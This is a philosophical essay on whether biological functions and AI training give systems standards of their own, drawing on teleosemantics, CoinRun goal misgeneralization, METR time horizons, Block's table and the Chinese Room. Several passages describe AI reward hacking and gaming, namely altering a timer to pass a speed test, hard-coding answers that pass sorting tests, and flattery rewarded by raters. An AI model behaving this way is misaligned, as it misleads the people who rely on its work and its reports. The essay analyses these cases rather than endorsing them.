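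Paul Sheldon Davies takes a similar view, and it underlies his objection that a heart unable to pump wouldn't be a heart at all. *Norms of Nature*, Metapsychology's review of his book, describes the three categories he uses: a general type that contains all the variants, a narrower type that selection favoured, and another that it didn't. In woodland blackened by soot, for example, selection favoured peppered moths with dark wings. Pale wings are a different variety, not dark wings that have gone wrong. Davies thinks a heart that can't pump likewise never belonged to the favoured type, or no longer does, so the standard for that type doesn't apply to it.

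Ema Sullivan-Bissett replies that this argument doesn't affect a heart that pumped for sixty years and then stopped. That heart did belong to the favoured type, and Davies gives no reason to think it had to keep its ability to pump to remain a member.

Hearts that are defective from birth need a further explanation, which Sullivan-Bissett bases on structure. She suggests that something counts as a heart if it descends from hearts that selection favoured for pumping and genes built it in roughly the way they built those hearts. People with Holt-Oram syndrome, about one in 100,000, have a mutation in a single gene that often leaves a hole in the wall between the two sides of the heart. The result is close enough to an ordinary heart to count as a defective one. If development had produced only a shapeless lump of tissue, it wouldn't be a heart at all, so it couldn't be a malfunctioning one.

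"Close enough" is vague, as she admits, and closeness can't be the whole answer. Dark and pale moths may also differ by a single gene, but neither is a defective version of the other. Pale wings spread because they hid moths on clean bark, whereas holes in the heart never spread by helping the animals that had them. If we add this history, we can use the selection account to distinguish a defect from a rival variety.

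### False alarms

A thing can work properly and still get something wrong. In Papineau's example, a cloud sets off the eagle call of nervous monkeys, but nothing in them is broken. Calling so readily causes false alarms, but it helps the monkeys survive because they miss fewer eagles.

John Haugeland argued that biology can explain this kind of proper working but not objective truth. Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, discusses his example of a bird that evolved to avoid yellow butterflies because, where it lives, most of them are poisonous and most other butterflies are harmless. Haugeland says that if the bird rejects a rare harmless yellow butterfly, we have no grounds for claiming it mistook the butterfly for a poisonous one, because its response can mean only what normally triggers it, yellow butterflies. He didn't think a community could supply truth either, because what is proper to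 say may still be false.

Toribio replies that the bird does make a mistake, because it may go hungry after rejecting good food, or die after eating a rare poisonous butterfly of another colour. She compares the bird to somebody who falls on the stairs because an optical illusion made twelve steps look like ten. That person's eyes work normally but misrepresent the stairs. *Biological mistake theory and the question of function* likewise argues that organisms' mistakes are a distinct phenomenon, not just a kind of malfunction.

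In the monkeys' case, this reply works only if the call means "eagle", as Papineau holds. But it might mean "there is some danger of an eagle". Calls set off by clouds could then be true, and looking up is a good policy because there is some danger. The monkeys' history doesn't clearly favour either reading, so Haugeland's objection has some force against very simple signals.

The objection has less force when different signals stand for different things according to a rule. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, answer a similar objection from Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin by considering how a sender and a receiver evolve together. In a dark hive, a honeybee that dances at 40 degrees to the right of vertical directs other bees 40 degrees to the right of the sun. The bees that follow her usually find food because dances correspond to places. The rule also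 gives a direction for a dance that no bee follows. If a bee follows a wrong dance and happens to find other flowers, she has benefited from a false signal. Dancing evolved because it was useful, but whether a particular dance is correct doesn't depend on whether it helps any bee.

### Are human purposes any different?

Daniel Dennett accepted that a signal's history may leave its meaning unsettled, and he thought the same was true of human thoughts. When his drinks machine moves to Panama, the quarter-balboa becomes the right coin. But it may be unclear whether this happens when the machine crosses the border, when its new owner plugs it in, or when she first collects the money. Dennett thought that once we know the machine's mechanism, its history and how people use it, there is no further fact to discover.

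People may be no different from the machine, even though they seem to know what they mean. Dennett imagined a man called Jones who is moved without his knowledge to a planet that has no horses, only "schmorses", which look just like them. When Jones first sees one and thinks it is a horse, he seems to be mistaken. But if he spends thirty years there riding and breeding schmorses, the same thought seems to be about schmorses, and to be true. The difference need not come from anything that happened inside him on a particular day, just as nothing changed inside the machine.

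In another of Dennett's stories, somebody who wants to see the twenty-fifth century has himself frozen inside a robot built to protect him until then. The robot must find energy, avoid danger and make plans that its builder could not have foreseen. Biologists sometimes describe our bodies in a similar way, as machines that genes built to preserve themselves. Dennett argued that if the robot's purposes are only derived from the man's, then ours are derived too.

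Genes aren't agents and don't literally want anything, so human purposes can still be original in the modest sense that nobody else's purposes gave them to us. Dennett's argument is more convincing against the stronger claim that something beyond our history, our workings and our dealings with the world fixes what our thoughts mean. If human minds don't have purposes in that stronger sense, it is unreasonable to deny that frogs have purposes just because they lack that kind too.

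### A way to fail and a reason to succeed

Calling a heart defective doesn't by itself give anyone a duty to repair it, and Capraru likewise denies that the norms set by functions are prescriptive.

Nguyen thinks functions are more closely tied to value. He relies on Mark Bedau's case of crystals that undergo natural selection in a lifeless world, which is meant to show that selection isn't enough for a function. In Nguyen's view, biological functions are good for the things that have them, which would explain why nothing in a crystal has a function.

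Parasites make this doubtful. Capraru discusses *Toxoplasma gondii*, which changes the behaviour of infected mice in ways that help the parasite spread. The parasite reproduces in cats, and infected mice can lose their fear of the smell of cats. If the function of this fearlessness is to spread the parasite, it fulfils that function when a cat eats the mouse. Nguyen could say that this is good for the parasite, but the mouse has no reason to want it.

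People can also reject the functions of their own organs. A man who has a vasectomy stops part of his body from doing what selection favoured it for. He hasn't made a mistake if he doesn't want children. If he later has the operation reversed, it will be because he now wants them.

Failing and having a reason to do better are harder to separate when the failure is an error in thinking. Toribio describes a logician, Joe, who knows that London is larger than Paris and has just learned that Paris is larger than St Louis, but then says that St Louis is larger than London. Unlike the bird, Joe should have known better, and Toribio doubts that any theory of biological function can explain this kind of error.

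A theory can explain why Joe's claim is false without explaining why he is to blame, since the claim would have been just as false if a misprinted atlas had misled him. Natural selection and learning might also explain how he became able to compare his beliefs and notice that they conflict. But they don't obviously explain why he ought to correct the mistake if nothing he wants depends on the size of St Louis.

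## Can training give an artificial system standards of its own?

An octopus that learns to twist the lid off a jar to reach a crab may acquire a function that none of its ancestors had, because its brain keeps the connections that worked. Training an AI system also keeps some internal settings and discards others according to their effects. If training is similar enough to learning or natural selection, a trained system could make mistakes by a standard that comes from its own history. But unlike the octopus, an AI system has developers who chose what to reward.

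### How training selects

Engineers call the adjustable numbers inside a language model its weights. Suppose the training text includes "The capital of France is Paris", and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2 after the first five words. The training program calculates an error from this probability:

error = −ln(probability of the word that actually came next)

For 0.2 the error is 1.61, and for 0.25 it would have been 1.39. The program then works out how fast the error would change if each weight went up slightly, and moves the weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

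new weight = old weight − step size × rate of change of the error

If a weight is 0.50, the rate of change is −2 and the step size is 0.01, the new weight is 0.52. The program adjusts all the weights at once, then continues with more text. Engineers call this method gradient descent.

Later training often uses rewards. The model might write eight answers to the same problem, three of which earn a reward. The training program then changes the weights to make those three answers more likely and the other five less likely.

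| | Natural selection | Training by prediction | Training by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies? | inherited traits in a population | possible values of one model's weights | one model's answers to the same problem |
| What counts as doing better? | leaving more young | a smaller error | a higher reward |
| What persists? | genes for the successful traits | weights that reduce the error | weights that make rewarded answers likely |
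| Who chose the test? | nobody | developers | developers |

Mutations occur whether or not they are useful, and selection later removes most of the harmful ones. Gradient descent calculates a useful change in advance, so the worse variants never exist. A weight still moves to 0.52 because of what it contributes to the model's predictions, which is the kind of explanation that a selected function requires. Engineers picture training as a descent into a valley of low error, so it can resemble Nagel's marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl more than it resembles selection, but nothing the marble achieves at the bottom explains why it stops there.

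Training by reward is closer to natural selection, since the model produces the rival answers. Unlike pebbles on a beach, the answers also compete, because their probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

Training can preserve side effects, just as natural selection preserved the thumping of hearts along with the pumping it favored. Suppose raters reward accurate answers, and the accurate ones happen to be longer. The model will become wordier, even though accuracy earned the reward. If the raters were rewarding length itself, wordiness would be more like the heart's pumping, because it would be an effect that training selected for.

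The main dispute is over what training selects for, rather than whether it counts as selection. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, rely on the claim that it does count, and Cojocariu (2023), a critic of their paper, grants this in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*

### Three standards for one answer

We could judge a trained model by what its developers intended, by what its training rewarded or by what its user wants. The table shows how these standards can conflict in four imaginary cases where the developers wanted the model to be honest.

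| What the model does | By the developers' intentions | By what training rewarded | By the user's wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells a quiz writer a popular falsehood that the raters believed | failure | success | failure |
| Corrects that falsehood, although raters marked such corrections down | success | failure | success |
| Praises a bad poem to please the poet, as raters preferred | failure | success | success |
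| Refuses to write a student's essay for her, as developers intended and raters preferred | success | success | failure |

The developers' intentions and the user's wishes are both facts about people. Either could change tomorrow while the model stayed the same, as the right coin for the drinks machine changed when its owner moved it to Panama. What training rewarded is a fixed fact about the past, and it helps explain why the model has its present weights. That makes it the best candidate for a standard of the model's own. It is also the candidate people are least likely to care about for its own sake, since nobody trains a model to get high training scores.

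### Did the program want the coin?

The rewards a system receives in training can fit more than one description of what it was rewarded for. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the program kept running to the right.

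The program failed by the standard of its developers, who wanted it to get the coin, but it did perfectly by the standard of the goal that best predicts its behaviour, which is to go right. Choosing the standard this way would make any regular mistake count as correct, as it did for the thermostat with the drifted sensor.

It is harder to say whether the program failed by the standard of its training. Every successful run had ended both at the coin and at the right-hand end of the level, so the record of rewards fits "get the coin" and "get to the end" equally well. Fodor's frogs raised the same problem, because every fly they ate was also a dark speck. But Millikan's reply to the quoverfly rule applies here too. The game gave a reward when the character touched the coin, and reaching the end without a coin there would have brought none. Running right persisted because it led to the coin,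 so its selected function is getting the coin, and the program failed by that standard.

The program may have contained nothing that represented coins, in which case it didn't mistake the end of the level for one. Similarly, a bacterium that follows a bar magnet to its death has failed to escape oxygen, even if it detected the magnetic field correctly.

The program also didn't apply the standard it failed to meet. Ryle's mountaineer notices a slip and tests the next foothold more carefully, but the program didn't turn back after passing the coin. If the researchers had moved the coin in one of every fifty training levels, running right would sometimes have earned nothing, and training would have tended to weaken the habit. Because the coin was always at the end of the level during training, the difference between reaching the coin and reaching the end never affected the weights.

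### Eleven hours or 270

A researcher who tests a model also has to decide what counts as success. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. It then estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. The same model could have a time horizon of 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and 270 hours if it counts as success.

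The model is equally capable in both calculations, although the results differ by more than a factor of twenty. Suppose the task is to write a fast program, and the model gets a passing score by altering the timer. It has succeeded by the scoring program's rule, but it hasn't started on what the person who set the task wanted. The lower figure is more useful to anybody who wants fast programs. But cheating can take skill, so a person who wants to know what the model can do shouldn't ignore the runs in which it cheated.

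Neither figure shows which standard is the model's own, which would depend on its training. If training rewarded passing scores however the model got them, it might have reinforced behaviour such as altering a timer. If the developers caught and penalised some of the cheating, they might have selected for honest work, or for cheating they couldn't detect. We can't tell which from the scores alone.

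### Facts, word patterns or raters' beliefs?

Suppose a language model generates the answer that a museum is open on Monday, when it is closed. If the part of the model that helped produce this answer was supposed to track the museum's opening hours, it misrepresented them. But perhaps it was only supposed to track what people write about museums, or what a rater would believe.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a model's internal states can be about the world itself. Drawing on teleosemantics, they set two conditions:

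- The state carries information about something in the world.
- Selection or learning kept the state because it carried that information.

Text satisfies the first condition indirectly, because the people who wrote it have seen museums and rain. Most people have never come into contact with enriched uranium, yet they can think about it because others have told them about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as one more link in this chain of communication.

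The second condition is harder to meet. In the first stage of training, a model's success depends only on how well it predicts the next fragment of text, so their main argument concerns later training. In their example, judges compare pairs of answers and prefer the one with more truth and fewer falsehoods, and training then makes such answers more likely. Weights survive partly because they helped the model give true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. The model doesn't have to be very accurate for this to work, just as sperm have the function of fertilising an egg even though most never do.

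*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, replies that the first stage of training gives a model states that represent which words occur together, and that later training shifts them towards representing human beliefs. Suppose the judges assess 100 statements and are wrong about five of them. A state that followed the judges' beliefs would earn 100 rewards, while one that followed the facts would earn 95.

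This objection is strong where the judges rely on what they already believe. A frog that snaps at a pellet gets no food, whatever any frog believes about pellets. But when a judge believes a falsehood, the model gets its reward for repeating it, and the truth has no influence. The objection is weaker if the judges look up the museum's hours, or if the developers find and correct the five errors. A defender could add that judges' beliefs are only one step in a longer chain, like the oxygen that helped antelopes climb to better pasture. The beliefs were useful for training because most of them were true. But they were useful to the company, so this reply makes truth the standard mainly because of what the company wanted.

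A model's states might also track something that fits none of these descriptions. In a later post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of such states may be partly or wholly "alien", because a model could track whatever features matter for its rewards without dividing up the world as people do. A state might respond to a mixture of truth, confidence and good grammar that has no name. The model's answer about the opening hours would still be false, but we might be unable to say exactly what the state had misrepresented.

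### The board inside the model

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text can sometimes be enough by itself. The same state of affairs can usually be described in many ways, so keeping track of it can take far fewer weights than memorising the sentences. Training will tend to favour the method that uses fewer weights.

Their best example is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained only to predict moves in written records of Othello. Players of Othello take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move can flip some of the opponent's discs. Nobody gave the model the rules or showed it a board. Even so, researchers found patterns in its activity that corresponded to whether each square was empty, held one of the current player's discs or held one of the opponent's. When they changed the pattern for one disc from the opponent's to the current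 player's, the model's predictions changed to match the altered board.

Changing the pattern was an important test because, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, finding information in a system doesn't show that the system uses it. A doctor can learn from the sound of a heartbeat, but the body doesn't use the sound. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) likewise argues that a match between a model's states and the world isn't enough to make those states about the world. It still considers it a real possibility that models trained only on text represent things outside language.

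Othello-GPT is good evidence that prediction can select for a hidden structure that the text never describes. It is weaker evidence about facts such as whether a museum will be open next Monday. The model could work out the board from the text alone because a complete list of moves determines where every disc is, but no collection of old guidebooks determines whether the museum will be open. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves regard games as a special case, because games have explicit rules, a fixed set of pieces, positions and legal moves, and definite conditions for success.

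### A connection borrowed from people

Cojocariu's criticism would apply even if every judge were always right. He accepts that training is selection, but asks what it selects against. A frog that keeps snapping at shadows goes hungry, because the animal whose states are supposed to detect flies is also the one that needs to eat them. In training, however, a person who can visit the museum reads a sentence about it and scores it. Cojocariu concludes that the model's connection to the world derives from the rater's.

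He imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. Going outside there means entering a near-vacuum, and the settlers soon talk about it differently. The model will still advise a tired settler to step outside for fresh air until somebody trains it on text written on Mars.

The example shows that the model depends on people, but a frog would not do much better. If we moved frogs to a pond with pellets and no flies, each frog would keep snapping at pellets, though it might starve. The frog dies from its own mistake, whereas on Mars the settler dies from the model's mistake and the model goes on giving the same advice. This difference seems real, but it concerns what is at stake for the model, not whether its advice is wrong.

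Others accept that models borrow from human practice but draw a milder conclusion. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), the world shapes what people do, which shapes their language, which shapes the training data and so the model's weights. On this view, if a model refers to anything, its reference derives from human practice. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) adds that a model trained only on language has access to truths about the world only through the people who supply its text and feedback, who can easily distort those truths.

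Coelho Mollo and Millière can agree with most of this. They distinguish how a state came to have its meaning from whether it has any meaning without an interpreter. A model learns about uranium from chemists, as nearly everybody does. The analogy isn't perfect, since people who have never seen uranium have at least seen other metals, while a model trained only on text has learned everything second-hand. But it's hard to see why a state could get its meaning from other people only if some related state got its meaning another way.

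### Meaning without a mind

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod thinks participants in this debate are looking for meaning in the wrong place. He finds it odd that the later stage of training should decide whether a model's states are about anything, when the earlier stage produces most of its impressive abilities. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that impressive abilities are irrelevant, because simple animals can have states that represent things and a complicated machine might have none. Their answer seems right. A little training could change what counts as a mistake without adding much ability, as when a shop assistant learns in a minute that she should now refuse old banknotes.

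Grindrod also doubts that the earlier stage could be enough, because a model trained on an elaborate invented language in which no word referred to anything would still learn to predict that language well. Good prediction therefore doesn't guarantee a connection to the world. But the example leaves open whether prediction can create one when the text does describe something. Similarly, if a detector worked in a world without flies, that wouldn't show that no frog detects flies.

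Grindrod's own account starts with public language. He draws on the philosopher Gareth Evans, who distinguished people who know someone personally from people who only use that person's name. Those who knew Aristotle established a practice of using his name, and others have since been able to join it without meeting him. Grindrod argues that a language model can join in too. When it outputs "The museum is open on Monday", the words have their ordinary English meaning, and the sentence is false if the museum is closed that day.

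Grindrod's account lets us judge quickly whether the model's sentence is a mistake, without examining the model's weights. But the standard it provides applies to sentences. A misprinted atlas also contains false sentences, and we don't say that the atlas has failed at thinking. The account therefore leaves open whether the model has standards of its own. It shows only that people can be right to call the output false before they settle that question.

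### Rewards from a checker

Developers can sometimes train a model without raters. A proof checker is a program that tests whether each line of a proof follows from earlier lines by fixed rules. Developers can let a model attempt thousands of theorems and reward the proofs that the checker accepts. They can also reward it for writing programs that give the right results.

The objection about human beliefs is then much weaker. Suppose all mathematicians believe a false theorem. Human raters would reward a persuasive argument for it, but a sound proof checker would reject every attempted proof. The model could also earn a reward for proving a true theorem that no mathematician believes. Its weights would persist because they produced valid proofs, and a proof can be valid even if nobody has read it. In this respect, a rule of logic can affect a model's training much as the presence of flies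 affected the ancestors of frogs.

An engineer who trains a model to prove theorems may have no idea how to prove them herself. She supplies the test, and the model learns through the selection of proofs that pass it. A pocket calculator is different because its engineer already knew how to multiply and built the circuits accordingly.

People still decide what to test. Suppose a mathematician wants a proof that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but when she types the statement into the checker, she leaves out the requirement that the two numbers be prime. The model proves that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two whole numbers, which is trivial, and the checker correctly accepts the proof. The model has succeeded by the standard used in training, but it hasn't proved what the mathematician wanted.

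Tests for computer programs leave a wider gap, because they usually cover only a few cases. Suppose a developer asks for a program that puts any list of numbers in order, and tests it on just two lists:

| List | Result the test requires | Program that sorts | Program that stores two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 5, 4 | 4, 5 | 4, 5 | 4, 5 |
| 9, 7, 8 | not tested | 7, 8, 9 | no answer |

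Both programs earn the full reward. If the model often writes programs that store the answers, training will reinforce the habit. In CoinRun, reaching the end without a coin would have earned nothing, so we could say that running right had failed. But here the stored answers pass the tests, and nothing in the history of rewards makes them a failure. The developer can only complain that she should have rewarded something else.

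A model that controls a robot can depend on the physical world more directly. In their later post, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which is trained on images, language and records of a robot's movements. If training keeps a state because it helps the robot put a cup on a shelf, keeping that state doesn't have to depend on a rater's opinion. The robot still doesn't need the cup, though. Replacing the rater with a checker or a physical task removes one of Cojocariu's objections, but the system still has nothing to lose if it fails.

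Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the post, objected that engineers also tune simple controllers until they guide a machine successfully. An engineer might adjust three numbers in a furnace controller until it holds the right temperature. If adjustment by results is enough to give a system a selected function, the controller has one too. A defender should probably accept this, because a selected function supplies a standard, but intelligence requires much more. Kidneys, for example, have functions without being intelligent.

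### Bred dogs and copied weights

The system may still seem to have no standards of its own, because its developers had purposes for it before they trained it. On this view, anything a designer makes has only derived purposes. Dogs are a good test of this view because people have selectively bred them for thousands of years.

Breeders gave pugs flat faces because buyers liked the look, and many pugs have trouble breathing as a result. Such a pug meets the breeder's standard, but its airways still fail to supply enough air. Airways had that function long before the breed existed, and the pug needs air regardless of what anyone prefers. The breeder added a standard to those that dogs already had, so having a designer doesn't mean that all of a thing's purposes come from the designer.

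Herding is different, because shepherds chose the dogs that were good at it. The collie's herding therefore has a derived purpose, but that purpose doesn't depend on what anybody thinks today, because the shepherds' wishes are now part of the dog's history, just as hard winters are part of a wolf's. If every shepherd died tomorrow, it would still be true that collies herd because their ancestors' herding led people to breed from them. A young collie that scattered the sheep would still be failing at herding, at least until enough generations had passed for the function to lapse.

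The weights of a language model have a similar history. If the company that trained the model goes bankrupt, the model still has the weights that earned rewards. But apart from what people trained it to do, the model has nothing that corresponds to the pug's need for air. Giving a bad answer or an invalid proof doesn't damage the model's stored file or the computer that runs it. On the organisational account, then, today's models have no standard of their own, however they were trained.

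On the selection account, trained models might have purposes that nobody gave them. Suppose developers want honest answers, but raters unwittingly give higher scores to flattering ones. Training keeps the weights that produce flattery because flattery earns high scores, though neither the developers nor the raters intended to make a flatterer. If flattery has a selected function here, that function doesn't come from what anyone wanted the model to do, so it is an original purpose in the same modest sense as the frog's. The clearest candidates for a model's own purposes are therefore effects that its developers would rather have avoided. Dennett would warn against making too much of this, since he thought human purposes were no more original than a robot's.

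Whether a model has functions depends on how it got its weights. If a company copies a trained model onto a thousand computers, each copy has its weights because training kept them in the first model. Each copy therefore inherits the first model's functions, much as a puppy inherits functions from its parents. Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast this with a "Swamp LLM", a version of Swampman in which a model's random starting weights happen to match a trained model's exactly. They think its outputs would be neither correct nor incorrect in themselves, though even brief further training could begin to give it functions.

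Suppose a company trains a model to recognise spam, and an advertising firm makes a copy. The firm uses the copy to find its most eye-catching slogans, which are the ones the copy scores highest as spam. At first, the copy's function is still to recognise spam, so a high score for a harmless slogan is a mistake by the standard of its training, even if the score is useful to the firm. But the firm keeps the copy, and makes more copies of it, because it finds good slogans. By Wright's formula, the new copies are there because they find slogans, so finding slogans is becoming their function. The original model, which still filters the company's mail, makes a mistake when it gives the same harmless slogan the same high score, even though its weights are identical to those of the copies.

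## What separates an intelligent machine from an imitation of one?

The standard for an imitation is resemblance to whatever it imitates, errors included. If a politician always mispronounces "nuclear", a comedian who pronounces it correctly while impersonating him has made a mistake. A copy of a spam filter can therefore have a different standard from the original, even though their weights are identical. Critics of language models often call their output "mere imitation", suggesting that the models have no standard except sounding like a person, but that is still a standard they can fail to meet.

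Calling a system a mere imitation could mean that it follows the wrong standard, matching what people say when it should match the facts. It could also mean that the system meets the right standard in the wrong way, like a student who copies her exam answers from a neighbour. It can't mean that nothing the system does would count as a mistake.

Each complaint needs a different test. We could check whether a system answers to the wrong standard by asking it questions that most people get wrong. To find out whether the student reached her answer the wrong way, we could move her to another desk or give her a question that nobody else in the room has answered.

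Some things are hard to imitate without being able to do them. Someone who could predict a chess grandmaster's next move in every position could play as well as the grandmaster by making those moves. Perhaps a perfect imitation of intelligent conversation would also require intelligence. The best-known reason to doubt this is a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined.

### A table of every conversation

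*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) argues against the view that intelligence is only a matter of how something behaves or would behave. Block began by improving that view. The Turing test relies on human judges, who are easily fooled. ELIZA was a keyword-matching chatbot with about two hundred lines of code, yet its creator's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Judges might also reject an intelligent machine because of its mechanical manner. Block therefore dropped the judge and supposed that we can define a "sensible" reply. Intelligence in conversation would then be the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might say. He said "capacity" because an intelligent person may be paralysed, or may prefer to seem stupid.

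Suppose that programmers list every possible conversation lasting up to an hour, and keep those in which one party's replies are all sensible. Each time a judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with exactly the words exchanged so far, and sends the next reply from it. The machine would reply sensibly to anything, but all it does is look things up. Block concluded that it has no intelligence, though the programmers needed plenty to create it.

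The table would pass most behavioural tests of intelligence. We can tell a soldier's skill from luck by asking how well he would shoot in a different wind, but a similar test would not expose the table, because it has a sensible reply to every other question the judge might have asked. If the judge objects to an answer, some stored conversation contains the same objection followed by an apology and a correction. The table could therefore produce all the outward signs of Ryle's self-correction and Brandom's commitments. Anyone who wants to keep Ryle's requirement that a performer applies a standard has to make it partly about how the performer works. Ryle would have resisted this, since he denied that having a disposition means being in a particular inner state.

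Block didn't think a machine has to work as we do to be intelligent. He imagined that we trade with Martians, enjoy their films and publish in their journals, and then discover that their minds process information quite differently from ours. He wrote that it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that they aren't intelligent. His argument rules out some ways of producing answers, but leaves open how many others would count as intelligent.

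In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) estimates the size of such a table. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, possible conversations of 100 words. Storing a reply of about 1,300 bits for each would take roughly 10⁴⁰³ bits, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The table's intelligence density, a measure the paper introduced, would be about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

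That doesn't answer Block, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If intelligence were just the ability to converse sensibly, a table that conversed sensibly would be intelligent, whatever its size. Choi also argues that no finite table could contain every sum, so a single question outside its range would expose it. But any sum typed in an hour has a limited length, and people also fail at sums too long to read.

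The table's size matters more for what we can infer from a conversation. No such table could fit in the universe, so a real machine that converses sensibly about almost anything must be doing something else. Choi estimates that a large language model has about 10¹² weights. At 32 bits each, they hold less than one part in 10³⁸⁹ of the information in the table, so the model can't store a separate answer for every conversation. This doesn't show that the model is intelligent, because ELIZA was also far smaller than any such table and had no intelligence.

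Hanoch Ben-Yami agreed that the table isn't intelligent, but argued in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) that we can tell this from its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. He compared the table to a suitor who recites love poetry while a friend whispers him the lines. The comparison captures what is wrong with the table, which gives only the answers its programmers chose in advance. But someone reading a transcript of the suitor's words couldn't tell him from a poet. If we count the whispering as part of his behaviour, "behaviour" includes much of what Block meant by the process behind it.

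### The man with the rulebook

John Searle's Chinese Room, which he described in 1980, was meant to exclude every program. A man who knows only English sits in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He follows the rules for matching and copying the characters, and passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding a word. Searle argued that a computer running the same program would understand no more than the man does. His reasoning went like this:

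- A program handles symbols according to their form, or syntax.
- Minds have thoughts with meanings, or semantics.
- Syntax isn't enough for semantics.
- So running a program isn't enough for having a mind.

According to the "systems reply", the man in the Chinese room is only one part of the system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. But suppose we ask him in Chinese whether he likes tea. He might answer in Chinese with an enthusiastic comparison of green teas, then tell us in English that he has no idea what we asked and drinks only coffee. His English reports seem a poor guide to whatever is producing the Chinese answers.

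Choi looks for the intelligence of Searle's Chinese room in its rulebook. A Chinese speaker could ask for 7,823 + 4,567 or any other sum, and a finite book can't list every answer, so it must contain rules for adding. People who understood Chinese wrote those rules, but the rules also produce answers to questions they never considered. This is a good reason to say that the room can add. Searle could agree and still deny that anything in the room knows that 7,823 could be a number of sheep. Choi claims only that correct syntax is enough for meaning where somebody can specify which answers are correct, and leaves the question of where meaning comes from to separate work.

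Others suggested connecting the program to a robot with cameras and arms. Searle replied that the camera signals would just be more meaningless symbols to the man. His story also leaves out where the rulebook came from. That omission matters if a system's history helps determine what its states represent, as some philosophers argue about trained models.

Like Shanker's argument about rule-following, Searle's seems to apply to brains too. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, notes that all a brain does "at bottom" is fire neurons, yet almost everyone agrees that this produces meaning. Searle thought that brains have special causal powers, which a computer simulating every neuron would still lack. But he never identified those powers, so it is hard to know how we could tell whether a machine had them. His argument is also about understanding, so someone could accept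 it and still think that a machine might be intelligent without understanding anything.

### The case that intelligent machines have arrived

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary published in *Nature* in February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued that it does. They began from a common definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Under this definition, general intelligence requires breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth within each. A pocket calculator has no breadth, however good it is at arithmetic. General intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every task, a humanlike way of working or superhuman ability.

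They don't propose a single test. Johnson, in an article for the University of California, describes the three levels of evidence they use:

- The Turing-test level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert level requires gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

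Chen and colleagues think the best language models already reach the expert level, and that demanding the superhuman level, which few people reach, would be unfair. We credit other people with intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues want to treat machines the same way.

They also answer several objections to calling models intelligent. Models state falsehoods, but they point out that people have false memories too. A lack of a body doesn't rule out intelligence, since we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio. Models need far more examples than children do, but a chess player who took ten years to reach master strength is no worse than one who reached it in a year. To the objection that models have no internal picture of the world, they reply that having one requires only being able to answer questions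 about what would happen if things were different.

Some of these replies are better than others. The example of the chess master shows that a skill learned slowly need not be worse. But Block's table could answer questions about what would happen if things were different, so having a picture of the world must require more than that ability. The comparison with false memories also assumes that the same standard determines what counts as a mistake for people and models. Somebody who misremembers a museum's opening hours was trying to get them right, but if a model's only standard is to produce likely text, an invented reference in the right format may not be a failure.

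### Fruit, fool's gold and stage magic

In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin says he thinks the definition fails immediately, because Block's table would satisfy it. He also denies that it is biased to judge people and machines differently on the same behaviour. In a grocery store, we can usually tell at a glance that something is fruit, but a glance would no longer be enough if we learned that many people had been working hard to make things that only look like fruit. Similarly, when somebody answers well, it is relevant to know that she has a human brain and isn't using a phone.

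Suppose a person who doesn't understand physics has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing an exam, while a person who understands it is almost certain to pass. Passing then multiplies the odds that a person understands physics by about 1,000. Now suppose a program trained on thousands of old exam papers has a 1 in 2 chance of passing without understanding anything. Passing then only doubles the odds that the program understands physics.

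Maudlin is right that how a system came to produce an answer affects what we can infer from it, but this makes exam results weaker evidence of intelligence, not evidence against it. He goes further and says language models prove that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being larger than the universe, but here he assumes that the models are unintelligent. He would more readily credit a silicon-based alien with intelligence, because it would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did. But an evolved alien might work as differently from us as Block's Martians do, so its evolution wouldn't show that it reaches its answers much as we do.

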